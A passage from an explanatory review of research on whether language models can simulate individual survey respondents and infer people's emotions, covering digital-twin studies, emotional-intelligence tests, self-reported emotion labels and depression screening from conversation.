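Twins also represent some groups better than others, which Peng and colleagues call representation bias. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the errors in Pew's test were especially large for Republicans and Black adults. A company that checked its twins only against its highest-income customers would probably overestimate how well the twins work.

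The fourth distortion is ideological. The twins were more likely than the people they simulate to answer that people are fair and can be trusted. Their answers also showed more willingness to pay taxes for other people's healthcare and less concern about technology, including hiring algorithms and targeted advertising. In one study, people and twins rated the creativity of ideas after being told where the ideas came from, and each group gave lower ratings to ideas from the other.

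The last is hyper-rationality. Peng and colleagues found that twins tended to answer factual questions correctly, including questions about fees and surcharges, even when the people they modeled didn't. This could cost a travel company money. If a customer doesn't know that the cheap fare excludes luggage, a twin that takes the exclusion into account may reject a fare the customer would have booked. The twin would then predict the wrong choice because it misrepresents what the customer believes, even if it represents their preferences correctly.

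The size of these problems depended on the subject. Correlations were higher for personality measures and questions about conflict or cooperation, and lower for political questions and those with a socially desirable answer. The researchers also tried other models, including GPT-5, but GPT-4.1 worked best overall. The models of late 2026 may do better, though a model can't learn that a particular customer hates Frankfurt airport by getting better at mathematics.

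### Agents built from interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) seems to show that language models can imitate individuals very well. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for two hours about their life stories and their views on current issues, with follow-up questions that depended on their answers. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. For each person, the researchers put the whole transcript into a model's prompt and told the model to imitate the person. The result, which they call a generative agent, is a digital twin made from an interview.

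The agents then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and behaviour. They chose the same answers as their human counterparts 68.85% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. The people took the survey twice, two weeks apart, and repeated their answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing 68.85 by 81.25 gives the study's main result, that the agents matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71% on this measure.

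Scores can exceed 100%, so a score of 85% isn't 85% of the best possible score. In the earlier example of people who answer randomly a fifth of the time, a perfect predictor would score 90 / 82, or 110%.

In April 2026, Park and colleagues revised *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* and retitled it *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. They list it as a working paper on a Stanford project page. In the revision, agents made from interviews score 83%, agents made from survey answers 82%, agents made from both 86%, and agents with only demographic facts 74%. The advantage of interviews over demographics is now 9 points, down from 14.

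### Why the two studies look so different

In the revised results, surveys did almost exactly as well as interviews, which counts against the idea that interviews reveal something surveys miss. In the first version, cutting 80% of the interview lowered the score only to 79%. Replacing the transcript with a bulleted list of facts lowered it to 83%, so the agents hardly depended on how people expressed themselves. Scientific American's *Can a Generative AI Agent Accurately Mimic My Personality?* quotes Michael Bernstein, one of Park's co-authors, as saying that two hours don't come close to capturing a whole person but do seem to give a sense of someone's attitudes.

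Much of the difference comes from how the researchers calculated the scores. Dividing the accuracy of Peng's twins by their panel's retest accuracy gives 74.8 / 81.7, or 92%, which is higher than the score of Park's agents. This is a rough estimate because the retest used different questions. But by the same calculation, random answers would score 77% in Peng's study and only 33% in Park's. Peng's measure gives partial credit for near misses, whereas Park's survey score counts only exact matches.

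The correlations differ for another reason. Park and colleagues calculated them across questions for each person, and Peng and colleagues across people for each question. Suppose Ann and Ben rate three statements from 1 to 7, and a model gives both of them the same answers:

| Statement | Ann | Ben | The model's answer for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| I want to arrive on time | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| I like to sit by the window | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
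| I enjoy long layovers | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

Across the three questions, the model's answers correlate at about 0.99 with both Ann's and Ben's, simply because they reflect that people like punctuality more than layovers. On any single question, the answers don't distinguish Ann from Ben. A high correlation across questions, the kind Park reports, may therefore reflect knowledge of people in general. A travel company that wants to know which customers prefer window seats needs a correlation across people on the same question, the kind Peng reports.

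The difference in questions probably matters too. Park's interviews covered some of the same themes as the General Social Survey, which is well known, so a model may have learned during training which answers tend to occur together. Peng's twins had to use personality scores and price choices to predict answers on subjects as different as luxury goods and book chapters.

Park's interview agents had a less clear advantage at predicting behaviour. In five economic games with real money, their errors weren't significantly smaller than those of agents given only demographic facts or a short self-description. People's own consistency also varied with the type of question. Their personality scores from the two sessions correlated at 0.95 and their choices in the games at 0.99, so an evaluator has to estimate the noise separately for each type.

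### Which design choices help

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, compared 60 ways of making twins, which combined three open models, five amounts of personal information, two formats, and reasoning switched on or off. They made twins of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. The twins had to answer 183 questions that the researchers had kept out of the prompts, and they gave over 2.1 million answers in total.

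Giving the model more information about the person helped the most. Adding 728 of the person's other answers to 38 demographic facts raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on average and the correlation by 0.22. Most of the improvement came before the last quarter of the answers was added. It was concentrated on questions where a model without information about the person predicted badly, which makes sense because personal information is most useful when someone doesn't give the usual answer.

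The choice of questions mattered less. Starting with the questions on which people's answers vary most worked no better than adding questions at random, although Kinzinger and Hartmann had expected those questions to be the most informative.

All three models were more accurate when given the original questions and answers than when given a prose summary. The difference averaged 6 to 7 points for two of the models and less than 1 point for the third. Summaries lose detail. For example, one woman chose "Does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for a question about getting annoyed when others take her attention away. The summary said that she doesn't get annoyed, which could equally describe someone who chose the second-lowest option.

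Reasoning before answering raised the correlation for two of the three models but hardly changed accuracy. It also made the models 3 to 21 times slower.

Gemma 4 had the best accuracy, 78.8%, and Qwen 3 had the best correlation, 0.590. That correlation is three times as high as Peng's, even though the models are small and run on a single chip. Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German survey contains more information that distinguishes people from one another than the personality and ability tests in *Twin-2K-500* do.

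A simpler explanation is that the answers to their questions were easier to deduce from the rest of the survey. Most of the questions concerned facts about people's lives, such as work, housing, income and migration. Only about 7 of the 183 were about attitudes, values or personality. If someone's other answers show that they rent their home, a model can work out that they don't have a mortgage on it without knowing anything about their tastes. Gemma 4 had a correlation of 0.362 when it knew only the demographic facts, almost twice what Peng's twins achieved with all the information they were given. The study is good evidence about how to build a twin, but weaker evidence about how well a twin can predict preferences.

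### When ordinary regression does better

When many people have already answered a question, a simple regression may predict other people's answers better than a language model does. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, tested this with a survey of 64,000 people in 64 countries. Four language models received facts about each person, such as income, health, employment and country, and predicted their life satisfaction on a ten-point scale.

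The regression's average error was 1.37 points. The models' average errors ranged from 1.57 for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 to 1.80 for Gemma 3, which is 31% worse than the regression. The gap between Gemma 3 and the regression is about 0.4 points, which the researchers say is about as much as losing a job or getting married changes life satisfaction. The difference would look trivial on Peng's accuracy measure, where the regression would score 85% and the models 80% to 83%.

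The comparison favours the regression because the researchers fitted it to tens of thousands of real answers. The models were also fairly weak even by the standards of 2025. But their mistakes followed a pattern that more computing power alone might not fix. They underestimated how much income and a sense of freedom matter and overestimated the effects of unemployment and poor health. Three of the four also gave too much weight to education. People write a great deal about education as a route to a good life, so a model could easily learn to overestimate how happy graduates are.

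An experiment with invented findings supports this explanation. The researchers told the models that one of two things, such as hearing unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion, raised life satisfaction and the other lowered it. They then asked about people whose descriptions fell between the two in wording. Three of the models gave these people in-between scores, as if similar wording meant similar satisfaction.

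The errors were largest for people least satisfied with their lives. A model that predicts close to the usual answer will make its worst mistakes about unusual people, who may be the ones a company or health service most needs to understand.

### How to test a twin

A tester should keep some of the person's answers out of the prompt and score the twin only on those. The held-out questions should be as new to the twin as the ones it will be used to answer. If the prompt includes "I hate waiting in airports", a question about airport waits mostly tests reading comprehension. A company that will only predict flight bookings can reasonably test the twin on flight bookings, but it shouldn't then rely on the twin to predict hotel bookings.

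Researchers should also ask the model the same questions with no personal information, and again with only demographic facts. *Synthetic Personalities* recommends the comparison with no personal information for every study of twins. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* varied the information in this way, using three levels of personal detail to predict how 1,511 people would react to social media posts. It also let the model predict that someone wouldn't react at all, which is sensible because people often scroll past posts.

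People should answer the held-out questions twice, a couple of weeks apart, so that the tester can estimate the score ceiling. The tester should report accuracy, the correlation across people for each question, and how much the twins' answers vary compared with people's. Another useful check is to give each twin the history of a different customer of the same age, sex and income. If the score hardly drops, the twin made little use of the individual's history.

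Suppose a travel company tests twins on the latest booking of each of 200 customers, 60% of whom chose the direct flight. The twins predict 66% of the choices correctly, which is better than always guessing the direct flight, but a regression on price and past bookings gets 65%, only two customers fewer. The company might as well use the regression for its existing routes and save the twins for a new route, where it has no bookings to fit a regression to.

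## Identifying the emotion a situation would usually cause

Most people would be upset if an airline cancelled their flight the night before an important meeting. A language model can predict that without knowing anything about the particular traveller. Models score well on tests of this ability, but their scores depend heavily on who wrote the answer key and how fully the question describes the situation.

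### From a judgement to an emotion

According to appraisal theory, an emotion follows from how a person judges an event. These judgements, called appraisals, include whether the person wanted the event, who caused it, how certain it is and whether anyone can change it. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) point out in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the same event can frighten one person, excite another and leave a third indifferent.

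Suppose the airline cancels the customer's direct flight on Monday evening. The first thing to judge is whether the customer wanted this. Someone dreading Tuesday's meeting might feel relieved. Someone who wanted to be there will feel something unpleasant, and the next thing to judge is who caused the cancellation. If the airline sold too many tickets, the customer will probably be angry with the airline. If the customer ignored an email asking them to confirm the booking, they are more likely to feel guilt or regret.

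If a snowstorm closed the airport, nobody is to blame, and the customer's emotion depends largely on whether they can still do anything. They will probably be frustrated if a later flight has seats but the booking page keeps crashing, and disappointed if there are no seats at all. If the airline has only warned that it might cancel, the outcome is still uncertain and the customer is more likely to be anxious.

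People also infer what someone wants and believes from their emotions, much as they infer a person's goal from their actions. For example, a customer who is furious about a cancellation probably wanted to travel and thinks somebody is to blame.

### What the emotional-intelligence tests ask

On the five emotional-intelligence tests that Schlegel and colleagues used, six language models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. Only two of the tests ask what someone feels, and the other three ask how to handle an emotion, so the averages reflect both abilities.

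A typical item in the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding describes Alfonso, whose unpleasant supervisor has left his workplace. The test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Under appraisal theory, the answer is relief, because something unwanted has ended.

| Test | What it asks | Where the answer key comes from | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
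| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | What someone most likely feels | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | Which two emotions someone feels | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | What someone should do in an upsetting situation | Experts | 78% | 52% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | What you would think when upset at work | Theory about helpful and unhelpful ways of coping | 86% | 56% |
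| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | What you would do about someone else's emotion at work | Theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

The models led people by 18 percentage points on the two tests that ask what someone feels, compared with 25 points overall. Their lead was largest, at 30 points, on the last two tests, which ask people what they themselves would think or do. Part of that lead may come from people's honesty about their habits, since someone who admits that they would blame themselves loses points even if they know that this is unhelpful.

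The human scores come from the original validation studies, which tested students, university staff and online workers. Schlegel and colleagues also gave the original tests, two of them in shortened form, to 467 new people online, who averaged 62%. A model that outscores the average person in these groups is better at choosing the answer a psychologist would mark correct. Models have an advantage because their training text includes a great deal of psychology. All the questions in both tests of what someone feels are also public, so some of them may be in that text.

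Schlegel and colleagues then had GPT-4 write new versions of all five tests and their answer keys. On average, people found the new versions as hard as the originals, but there were large differences on individual tests. People got 93% on GPT-4's version of the emotion-management test, compared with 69% on the original. On its version of the test that asks for two emotions, they got only 47%, compared with 68%. That version included several questions on which few people chose GPT-4's answer. Either GPT-4 wrote those questions badly or it combined emotions differently from how most people would.

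### Reasoning in both directions

Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of inferences in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*. In one of their stories, Amy is applying to two colleges. The researchers created eight versions by varying which college she wants, whether she thinks she can influence the decision, and which college accepts her. For each version, they hid one fact and asked for it, such as what Amy feels, which college accepted her, or which one she wanted.

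In one set of stories, the researchers used appraisal theory to assign one of four emotions to the character. People who get what they wanted are joyful if they had some control over the outcome and grateful if they didn't. People who don't get it are frustrated if they had some control and disappointed if they didn't. A second set of stories varied whether the outcome was safe and whether the person expected it. The researchers produced 1,280 questions from 20 background stories, and half of the questions included a picture of the character's face. About 20 people answered each question.

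Each score is the percentage of answers that matched the one most people gave. On text-only, four-option questions about the emotion in stories like Amy's, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62% and people averaged 64%. In the second set, Claude was better than people at inferring the outcome from the emotion (89% compared with 76%) but worse at inferring whether the character had felt safe (61% compared with 70%).

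The comparison favors the models because, as with the life stories, a model can outscore people just by picking the most common answer. If 12 of 20 people answer "disappointed", the people score 60% on average, while a model that gives that answer scores 100%. Claude's 62% means it missed the most common answer on more than a third of the questions about Amy-style emotions, though the average participant did no better.

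Appraisal theory itself did worse than either. On questions about emotions in the safety stories, the label assigned from theory matched the majority's answer only 41% of the time. One reason may be that the label for a safe and unexpected outcome is "surprised", while many readers would probably say "relieved". Gandhi and colleagues used only two appraisals at a time, whereas a review they cite found 47 that researchers have linked to emotions. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the Alfonso test, because its answer key also comes from appraisal theory and may sometimes differ from the answer most people give.

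### Why another study called this reasoning fragile

A year later, *Large language models show fragile cognitive reasoning about human emotions* reached a much more negative conclusion. Bhattacharyya and colleagues later revised the paper and retitled it *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025). The earlier version gave six models 274 everyday scenarios, each meant to evoke one of 15 emotions. The models rated each scenario on 17 appraisals, such as how pleasant or fair it was and how much effort it took.

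A simple statistical program then predicted the intended emotion from the ratings. It did well on challenge and boredom but badly on frustration, disgust, sadness and shame. With ratings from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, its F1 for disgust was only 0.16. It did much better when it only sorted the emotions into four groups, based on whether they were pleasant and whether they were energetic.

The two studies tested different models, but that doesn't easily explain why their results disagree. Gandhi's study found better performance even though its models were older, and older models usually do worse. Llama 3 8B lowered the results in the other study, but the stronger models there also had trouble with several emotions.

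The scenarios explain some of the difference. Gandhi's stories explicitly include the appraisals, such as Amy's belief that admissions are mostly random, and offer two or four answers to choose from. The models Bhattacharyya tested had to infer how much control someone had and rate it numerically.

The difference in scoring probably explains most of the difference in results. Gandhi and colleagues compared models' answers with people's answers to the same questions. The earlier version of Bhattacharyya's study had no human ratings of its scenarios, so it compared the models' ratings with theory and with a 1985 study in which people had described different situations. Gandhi's results show that ordinary people can also score poorly when judged against theory.

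The revision supports this explanation. In it, 72 Americans and eight models, including the 2026 models GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, rated scenarios from a set of 270. The emotion was much easier to identify from the models' ratings than from people's. The models' apparent weakness in the earlier version may have been mostly due to the difficulty of the task. The two versions aren't directly comparable, because the revision dropped Llama 3 and told both people and models which emotion they were supposed to have felt.

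The paper's new criticism is that models separate emotions too neatly. Models rated different cases of the same emotion as more alike than people did, and different emotions as further apart. For example, a person might rate the anger of being cheated by a friend quite differently from the anger of waiting in for a late delivery, while a model rates the two similarly. Models from different companies also agreed with one another more than separate groups of people did.

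Some of the variety in the human ratings could be noise, since each scenario had fewer than four raters on average. But much of it was real, because people's individual ways of rating were fairly consistent across two halves of the scenarios, with a correlation of 0.66. In one family of open models, the tidiness was present before the training that turns a model into an assistant, so changing only that training seems unlikely to remove it.

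### Other languages and cultures

Most of this evidence comes from English-speaking people in a few rich countries. Schlegel and colleagues, whose tests come from Australia and Switzerland, warn that a response considered correct there may be inappropriate elsewhere.

In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from 2025, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the same questions in Chinese and English. All nine scored higher in Chinese on average. The table gives the average across the nine models for four of the tasks.

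| Task | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emotion that is apparent | 60% | 51% |
| Recognising a hidden emotion | 47% | 29% |
| Predicting an emotion | 48% | 43% |
| Judging what is socially appropriate | 64% | 64% |

Even the American models did better in Chinese, so poor English is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers work in Shanghai and Beijing, so the questions may have lost cues in translation into English. That would fit the pattern in the table, because recognizing a hidden emotion depends on small details of wording.

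One hidden-emotion question describes a senior employee who dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature without suggesting anything better. The junior colleague asks if there are any specific suggestions. Most models identified the emotion as "grievance", but the expected answer was "aversion/dissatisfaction". "Grievance" is presumably a translation of *weiqu*, a common Chinese word for feeling wronged that has no close English equivalent. English readers might find either answer odd. A lower score in English can therefore reflect a mismatch between Chinese and English emotion words as well as a failure to understand the situation.

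Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country doesn't reliably help. In the earlier version of Bhattacharyya's study, the models answered as people from the United States, Mexico, Nigeria, Denmark and Japan, and their appraisals didn't differ detectably by country. Giving the models different personalities changed the ratings a great deal. The researchers had removed culturally specific references from the scenarios, which gave culture less chance to affect the ratings. But earlier research has found that people in different cultures appraise events differently, so the lack of a detectable difference is suspicious. The models seem to have treated one set of reactions as universal, whereas they tend to exaggerate differences between groups when predicting people's values.

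### Emotion concepts inside Claude

A model could answer all these questions by matching words, without forming a general idea of anger or fear. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found evidence of something more general than word matching. Goldenberg and Gross report that the Anthropic team identified 171 patterns of activity that represent emotion concepts, such as curiosity, frustration and desperation.

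According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), these patterns carry over between very different contexts, and related emotions have similar patterns. The main differences between patterns roughly match how pleasant and how energetic the emotions are. Artificially changing the patterns also changed the model's behaviour, so they help produce its output.

Claude has separate representations for the emotion of whoever is speaking and for that of the other speaker. An assistant needs both, because it has to recognise a customer's irritation without writing an irritated reply. The representations for the current speaker overlap with those the researchers found using stories about third parties, so Claude seems to use much the same concept of irritation for a character in a novel as for someone in a conversation.

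Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning internal states that work somewhat like emotions, whether or not Claude feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross disagree, because they see no evidence that these states reorganise Claude's processing the way fear narrows a person's attention and speeds up decisions. They think the states are better described as representations of what emotion words mean. Representing those meanings is what a model needs to identify emotions in a text, so the two sides largely agree on that narrower question.

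Goldenberg and Gross also object that the patterns are too consistent. Brain researchers haven't found one reliable pattern of activity for each human emotion, and the same emotion varies between people and occasions. They therefore think a consistent fear pattern looks more like a learned concept than a flexible judgement of a situation. This doesn't quite follow, because Claude could judge each situation flexibly and still represent its conclusion the same way each time, much as people use the word "fear" for many different fears. Still, their objection fits the finding that models rate different cases of an emotion too similarly.

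### When the description leaves out the judgements

Test questions often supply the most important information. In one story from the Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test, Rachel is at a concert by her favourite band. The story includes her reactions: she feels like singing, her heart beats faster and she wishes the moment could last forever. People seldom describe their own reactions in this much detail.

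Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) built *CAREBench* from 1,000 accounts of real events, each about 95 words long. The people involved also explained how they had judged what happened. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then tried to infer those judgements from the accounts alone. The models were fairly good at inferring how much an event mattered to someone. They had the most trouble with whom the person held responsible, how much control the person felt they had and how certain things seemed. Those judgements help distinguish anger from guilt, or fear from disappointment.

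The person's own explanation significantly improved the models' ratings of the judgements, but explanations the models wrote themselves usually made their results worse. For example, GPT-5.2's F1 for identifying negative emotions fell from 0.63 to about 0.53. The models tended to exaggerate when describing how someone had seen an event, which may have distorted their later answers.

In Gandhi's study, by contrast, asking models to reason step by step raised their agreement with people by about seven points on average. The scoring differed, since Sun and colleagues used each person's own account as the standard. The stories also differed, because Gandhi's models mostly had to combine judgements already stated in the story, while Sun's had to guess those judgements first, and reasoning at length from a bad guess can make the answer worse.

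Models therefore have a good general knowledge of which emotions usually go with which judgements, and can apply it when a text describes the situation fully. The message "Fine, just book whichever flight" doesn't give that much detail. If the customer thinks the assistant has wasted their time, they are probably annoyed with it. If they left the booking too late, they may be annoyed with themselves, and if all three flights suit them, they may not feel much. A model can work out the likely emotion in each case, but it can't determine from the message which case applies.

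## Identifying what a real person felt

Someone would have to ask the customer to find out whether "Fine, just book whichever flight" came from annoyance, regret or no strong feeling. Most research on emotion in text instead pays other people to label the text. Language models look much less capable in the few studies that do ask the writers and speakers than they do on emotional-intelligence tests.

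### People who labelled their own posts

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, recruited 123 American social media users, who uploaded 729 of their own posts from the past year. The users ticked every emotion they thought each post expressed, from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three were of the same age group, sex and race as the user who wrote it, and three differed in at least two of these. Five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received the same screenshots and much the same instructions.

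The researchers compared each labeller group's majority vote with the author's labels. The scores are averages over the 28 categories.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| People of the same age group, sex and race | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Other people | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models beat both groups of people, but only on recall. They found about half of the emotions that authors had marked, partly by marking more emotions, and they called only 0.1% of the posts neutral, compared with 6.3% for the authors. Majority voting probably also lowered people's recall, because it drops any emotion that only one person in three notices, and people disagreed with one another more than the models did. When Li and colleagues scored people individually, those who shared the author's background had an average recall of 0.39, although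 that figure averages over posts instead of emotions.

Some errors were near misses, such as joy instead of excitement. Merging the 28 categories into seven raised F1 to 0.54 for the models, 0.47 for people like the author and 0.45 for the others, so near misses account for only some of the errors. Telling the models the author's age group, sex and race made almost no difference.

Everyone identified emotions well when writers used "happy" or "thank you". The worst mismatches often involved posts with few emotional words, Reddit comments shown without the surrounding discussion, and posts that sounded emotional but that their writers called neutral. One writer posted "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and marked love, excitement and optimism. A reader could guess love and excitement, but probably not optimism.

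### A plausible label that is wrong

Suppose the flight customer arrives and posts, "Finally made it to Chicago. Big meeting in the morning!" The customer labels the post with relief and nervousness, and a model labels it with relief, excitement and optimism. The model found one of the customer's two emotions and added two wrong ones, which gives it an F1 of 0.4.

The model wrongly chose excitement for this customer, who is afraid of losing a client. Most readers would probably make the same mistake, because people who put an exclamation mark after mentioning a big meeting are usually looking forward to it.

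The people who wrote the posts marked what they thought the posts expressed, which may differ from what they felt. If the customer added the exclamation mark because the boss follows the account, they might well tick "excitement" because they wanted to seem excited. The model would then score better without getting any closer to what the customer felt. So agreement with what the writers felt could be lower than 0.40. Li and colleagues thought that 9% of the writers' labels didn't fit the posts, but kept them because no outsider can verify what a writer felt.

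*Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could infer the words people had chosen to describe their own feelings. The researchers collected 33,679 Reddit passages containing phrases like "I feel sad", hid the emotion word and asked models to fill it in. In one passage, the hidden word is "afraid", because the writer has just got a film role and the director doesn't know that the writer can't act.

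GPT-4o gave the exact word 31% of the time, or 36% after seeing four similar examples. Exact matching is strict, since it counts "angry" as wrong when the writer said "furious". But even on a looser test that compared only the basic emotions people associate with each word, GPT-4o's answers without examples matched fully just 39% of the time. Asking models to reason step by step didn't help any model much and made most of them worse.

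Three emotion experts then read 213 posts that the model and the writer had labelled with clearly different words. The experts didn't know which word was whose. By majority vote, they preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89, and found both equally good for 5. They reached no majority on the rest. A company that asked experts whether its model's labels looked plausible would therefore have approved nearly half of these errors.

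### Learning to agree with observers

Developers usually train emotion detectors on observers' labels, which are much easier to collect than self-reports. Suppose a speaker is very nervous but keeps a steady voice. On a scale from 1 (calm) to 7 (agitated), the speaker would rate their own feeling 6, but observers rate it 2. Training on the observers' labels penalises a model for correctly predicting 6 and rewards it for predicting 2.

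El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, measured how much this matters. They trained models to predict observers' ratings of podcast clips, one from the sound and the others from transcripts. They then tested the models on 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes each. The speakers had rated their own state immediately after speaking. The table gives the concordance between the models' ratings and each criterion, with one transcript model as an example.

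| What the model rated | What it received | Concordance with observers | Concordance with speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How calm or excited the speaker was | Sound | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| How calm or excited the speaker was | Transcript | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| How pleasant the feeling was | Sound | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| How pleasant the feeling was | Transcript | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The comparison isn't perfect, because observers rated short segments while speakers rated whole monologues. But averaging the models' ratings over each monologue didn't close the gap.

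The observers did no better than the models. Their average ratings had a concordance with the speakers' ratings of 0.35 for pleasantness, about the same as the best models in the study, and −0.18 for excitement. A model that copied these observers perfectly would get the same scores, so making models better at imitating observers would not help them identify what speakers feel.

Avoiding observers' labels isn't enough to solve the problem either. OpenAI's open language model gpt-oss-20B scored 0.04 for excitement and 0.34 for pleasantness without extra training for this task. Perhaps the transcripts contain too little information about how excited people felt.

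Models did better on a set of acted conversations. The audio model's concordance with the actors' own ratings was 0.53 for excitement and 0.42 for pleasantness. But the actors rated themselves after watching the recordings, so they were partly judging their performance from the outside. Someone testing a model should instead ask people how they feel at the time.

*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* compared Gemini 3.5 Flash's ratings of the emotions in 450 remarks from therapy sessions with those of six human raters. Average agreement was 0.74, where 1 is perfect. That is a good reason to use the model in place of the raters, but it doesn't show that either the model or the raters correctly identified what the clients felt.

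### When the subject is personal

Models seem to do much better when people talk about something that matters to them. El-Tawil and colleagues sorted the monologues by personal significance, on a scale from 1 to 5. gpt-oss-20B's concordance with speakers on pleasantness was 0.8 for the most personal monologues, 0.49 at the next level down and close to zero for the least personal. In the acted conversations, it was 0.7 at the top level and about 0.25 at the bottom.

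This makes sense, since someone describing their divorce usually reveals more about their feelings than someone describing a recipe. But the ratings of how personal each monologue was also came from gpt-oss-20B, not from the speakers, and the researchers checked a random tenth of them for obvious errors. The model may have given its highest ratings to monologues whose words already made the speaker's feelings plain, which would make the result partly circular.

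The most personal monologues may also include more of the very happy and very unhappy ones. That could raise concordance, which tends to be higher when people's feelings differ more, even if the model's typical error stays the same. The researchers found almost no correlation between personal significance and pleasantness, but that could also happen if very pleasant and very unpleasant monologues both scored high on significance.

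*Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) tested empathic accuracy, the skill that Ickes measured in conversations. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini received transcripts of people telling emotional stories from their own lives, and 127 students either read the same transcripts or watched the original videos. The models judged both positive and negative emotions at least as accurately as the students did. This is good evidence that models can match people at judging emotions when someone talks at length about an emotional experience.

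### Adding a voice or a history

So far there is little evidence that hearing a voice, as the booking assistant would over the phone, makes models much better at inferring feelings. People in the experiments that Hodges and Kezer describe did better with a recording than with a transcript. But in the monologues, sound mainly helped the model agree with observers about how excited the speaker seemed, and was almost no help in inferring how excited the speaker reported feeling. The students who watched videos, with voices, faces and gestures, did no better than models that had only the words.

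Knowing how someone has felt before could also help, because a word like "okay" can mean a good day for one person and a bad day for another. A shared task at SemEval, a series of language-technology competitions, tested this using American service workers who repeatedly answered the question "How are you feeling?" and rated their own mood. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which used GPT-5. Its ratings correlated with the workers' own at 0.67 for how pleasant they felt and 0.55 for how energetic they felt. These are good results, but the workers were answering a direct question about their feelings, and almost half of the answers were just lists of feeling words.

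In a smaller experiment with an open model, the workers' histories added little. The correlation for pleasantness was 0.65 when the prompt included 15 of a worker's earlier answers and ratings, compared with 0.63 or 0.66, depending on the prompt, when it included 15 examples from other workers. History may matter more for energy, since the winning system did best on that measure for workers whose earlier answers it had seen.

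Past ratings were more useful for predicting how a worker's mood would change next. A small program that used only past ratings and the worker's identity reached a correlation of about 0.68 for both measures. Adding the text to a simple baseline lowered its correlation for pleasantness from 0.62 to 0.43. Past ratings predict change partly because the scale has limits. Someone who has just given the highest rating can only stay there or go down, so the last rating predicts the next change without any insight into the person.

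Behaviour may also provide context. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (2026), language models can use teenagers' smartphone data to predict that a depressed mood will emerge within days.

### Detecting depression from conversation

The Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ), a standard self-report for depression, asks how often someone has had each of eight or nine symptoms. A total of 10 or more is a positive screen, which calls for further assessment but isn't a diagnosis. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, a review of research on screening, found that models performed about as well as standard questionnaires but that more evidence from real-world settings is needed.

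Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, trained an open model to predict its users' scores on the PHQ, a depression questionnaire, from their first week of conversation (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026, *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*). For 422 new users, the predicted and reported scores correlated at 0.67. Earlier studies cited in the paper found correlations of only 0.29 to 0.39 for Facebook posts and text messages, probably because people tell a mental-health chatbot about their sleep and mood but seldom post about them. One of the Facebook models had a correlation of 0.39 for White users and 0.13 for Black users.

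The self-reports have errors too. Tieleman and colleagues used another language model to compare users' conversations with their questionnaires, and it flagged direct contradictions in 10% of all cases and in a third of cases where the user had reported minimal symptoms. Some of these users may have played down their symptoms on the form, so the predictions might occasionally be more accurate than the questionnaire scores used to grade them.

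A model can also be good at ranking people by severity but bad at deciding whom to flag. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, combined 11 open models with different prompts and scoring methods to make 880 automated raters, which all rated the same 189 interviews. About 30% of the people interviewed had a positive PHQ screen. Two raters, one based on Qwen2.5 7B and one on Mistral 7B, ranked people almost equally well. But per 100 people, the first would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30 positive screens, while the second would flag 80 and miss 1.

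The choice of rating model explained 30% of the variation in symptom scores, while stable differences between the people explained only 10.5%. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically caused a 21-percentage-point change in the share of people flagged.

Lin then used questionnaires from 40 people to reset the threshold for each of the better raters. Their accuracy on the remaining people rose from 61% to 75%, compared with about 70% for a program that never flagged anyone. Two raters with reset thresholds still disagreed on one person in five. Larger models ranked people better, but they weren't better at choosing the threshold.

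### Error rates when a condition is rare

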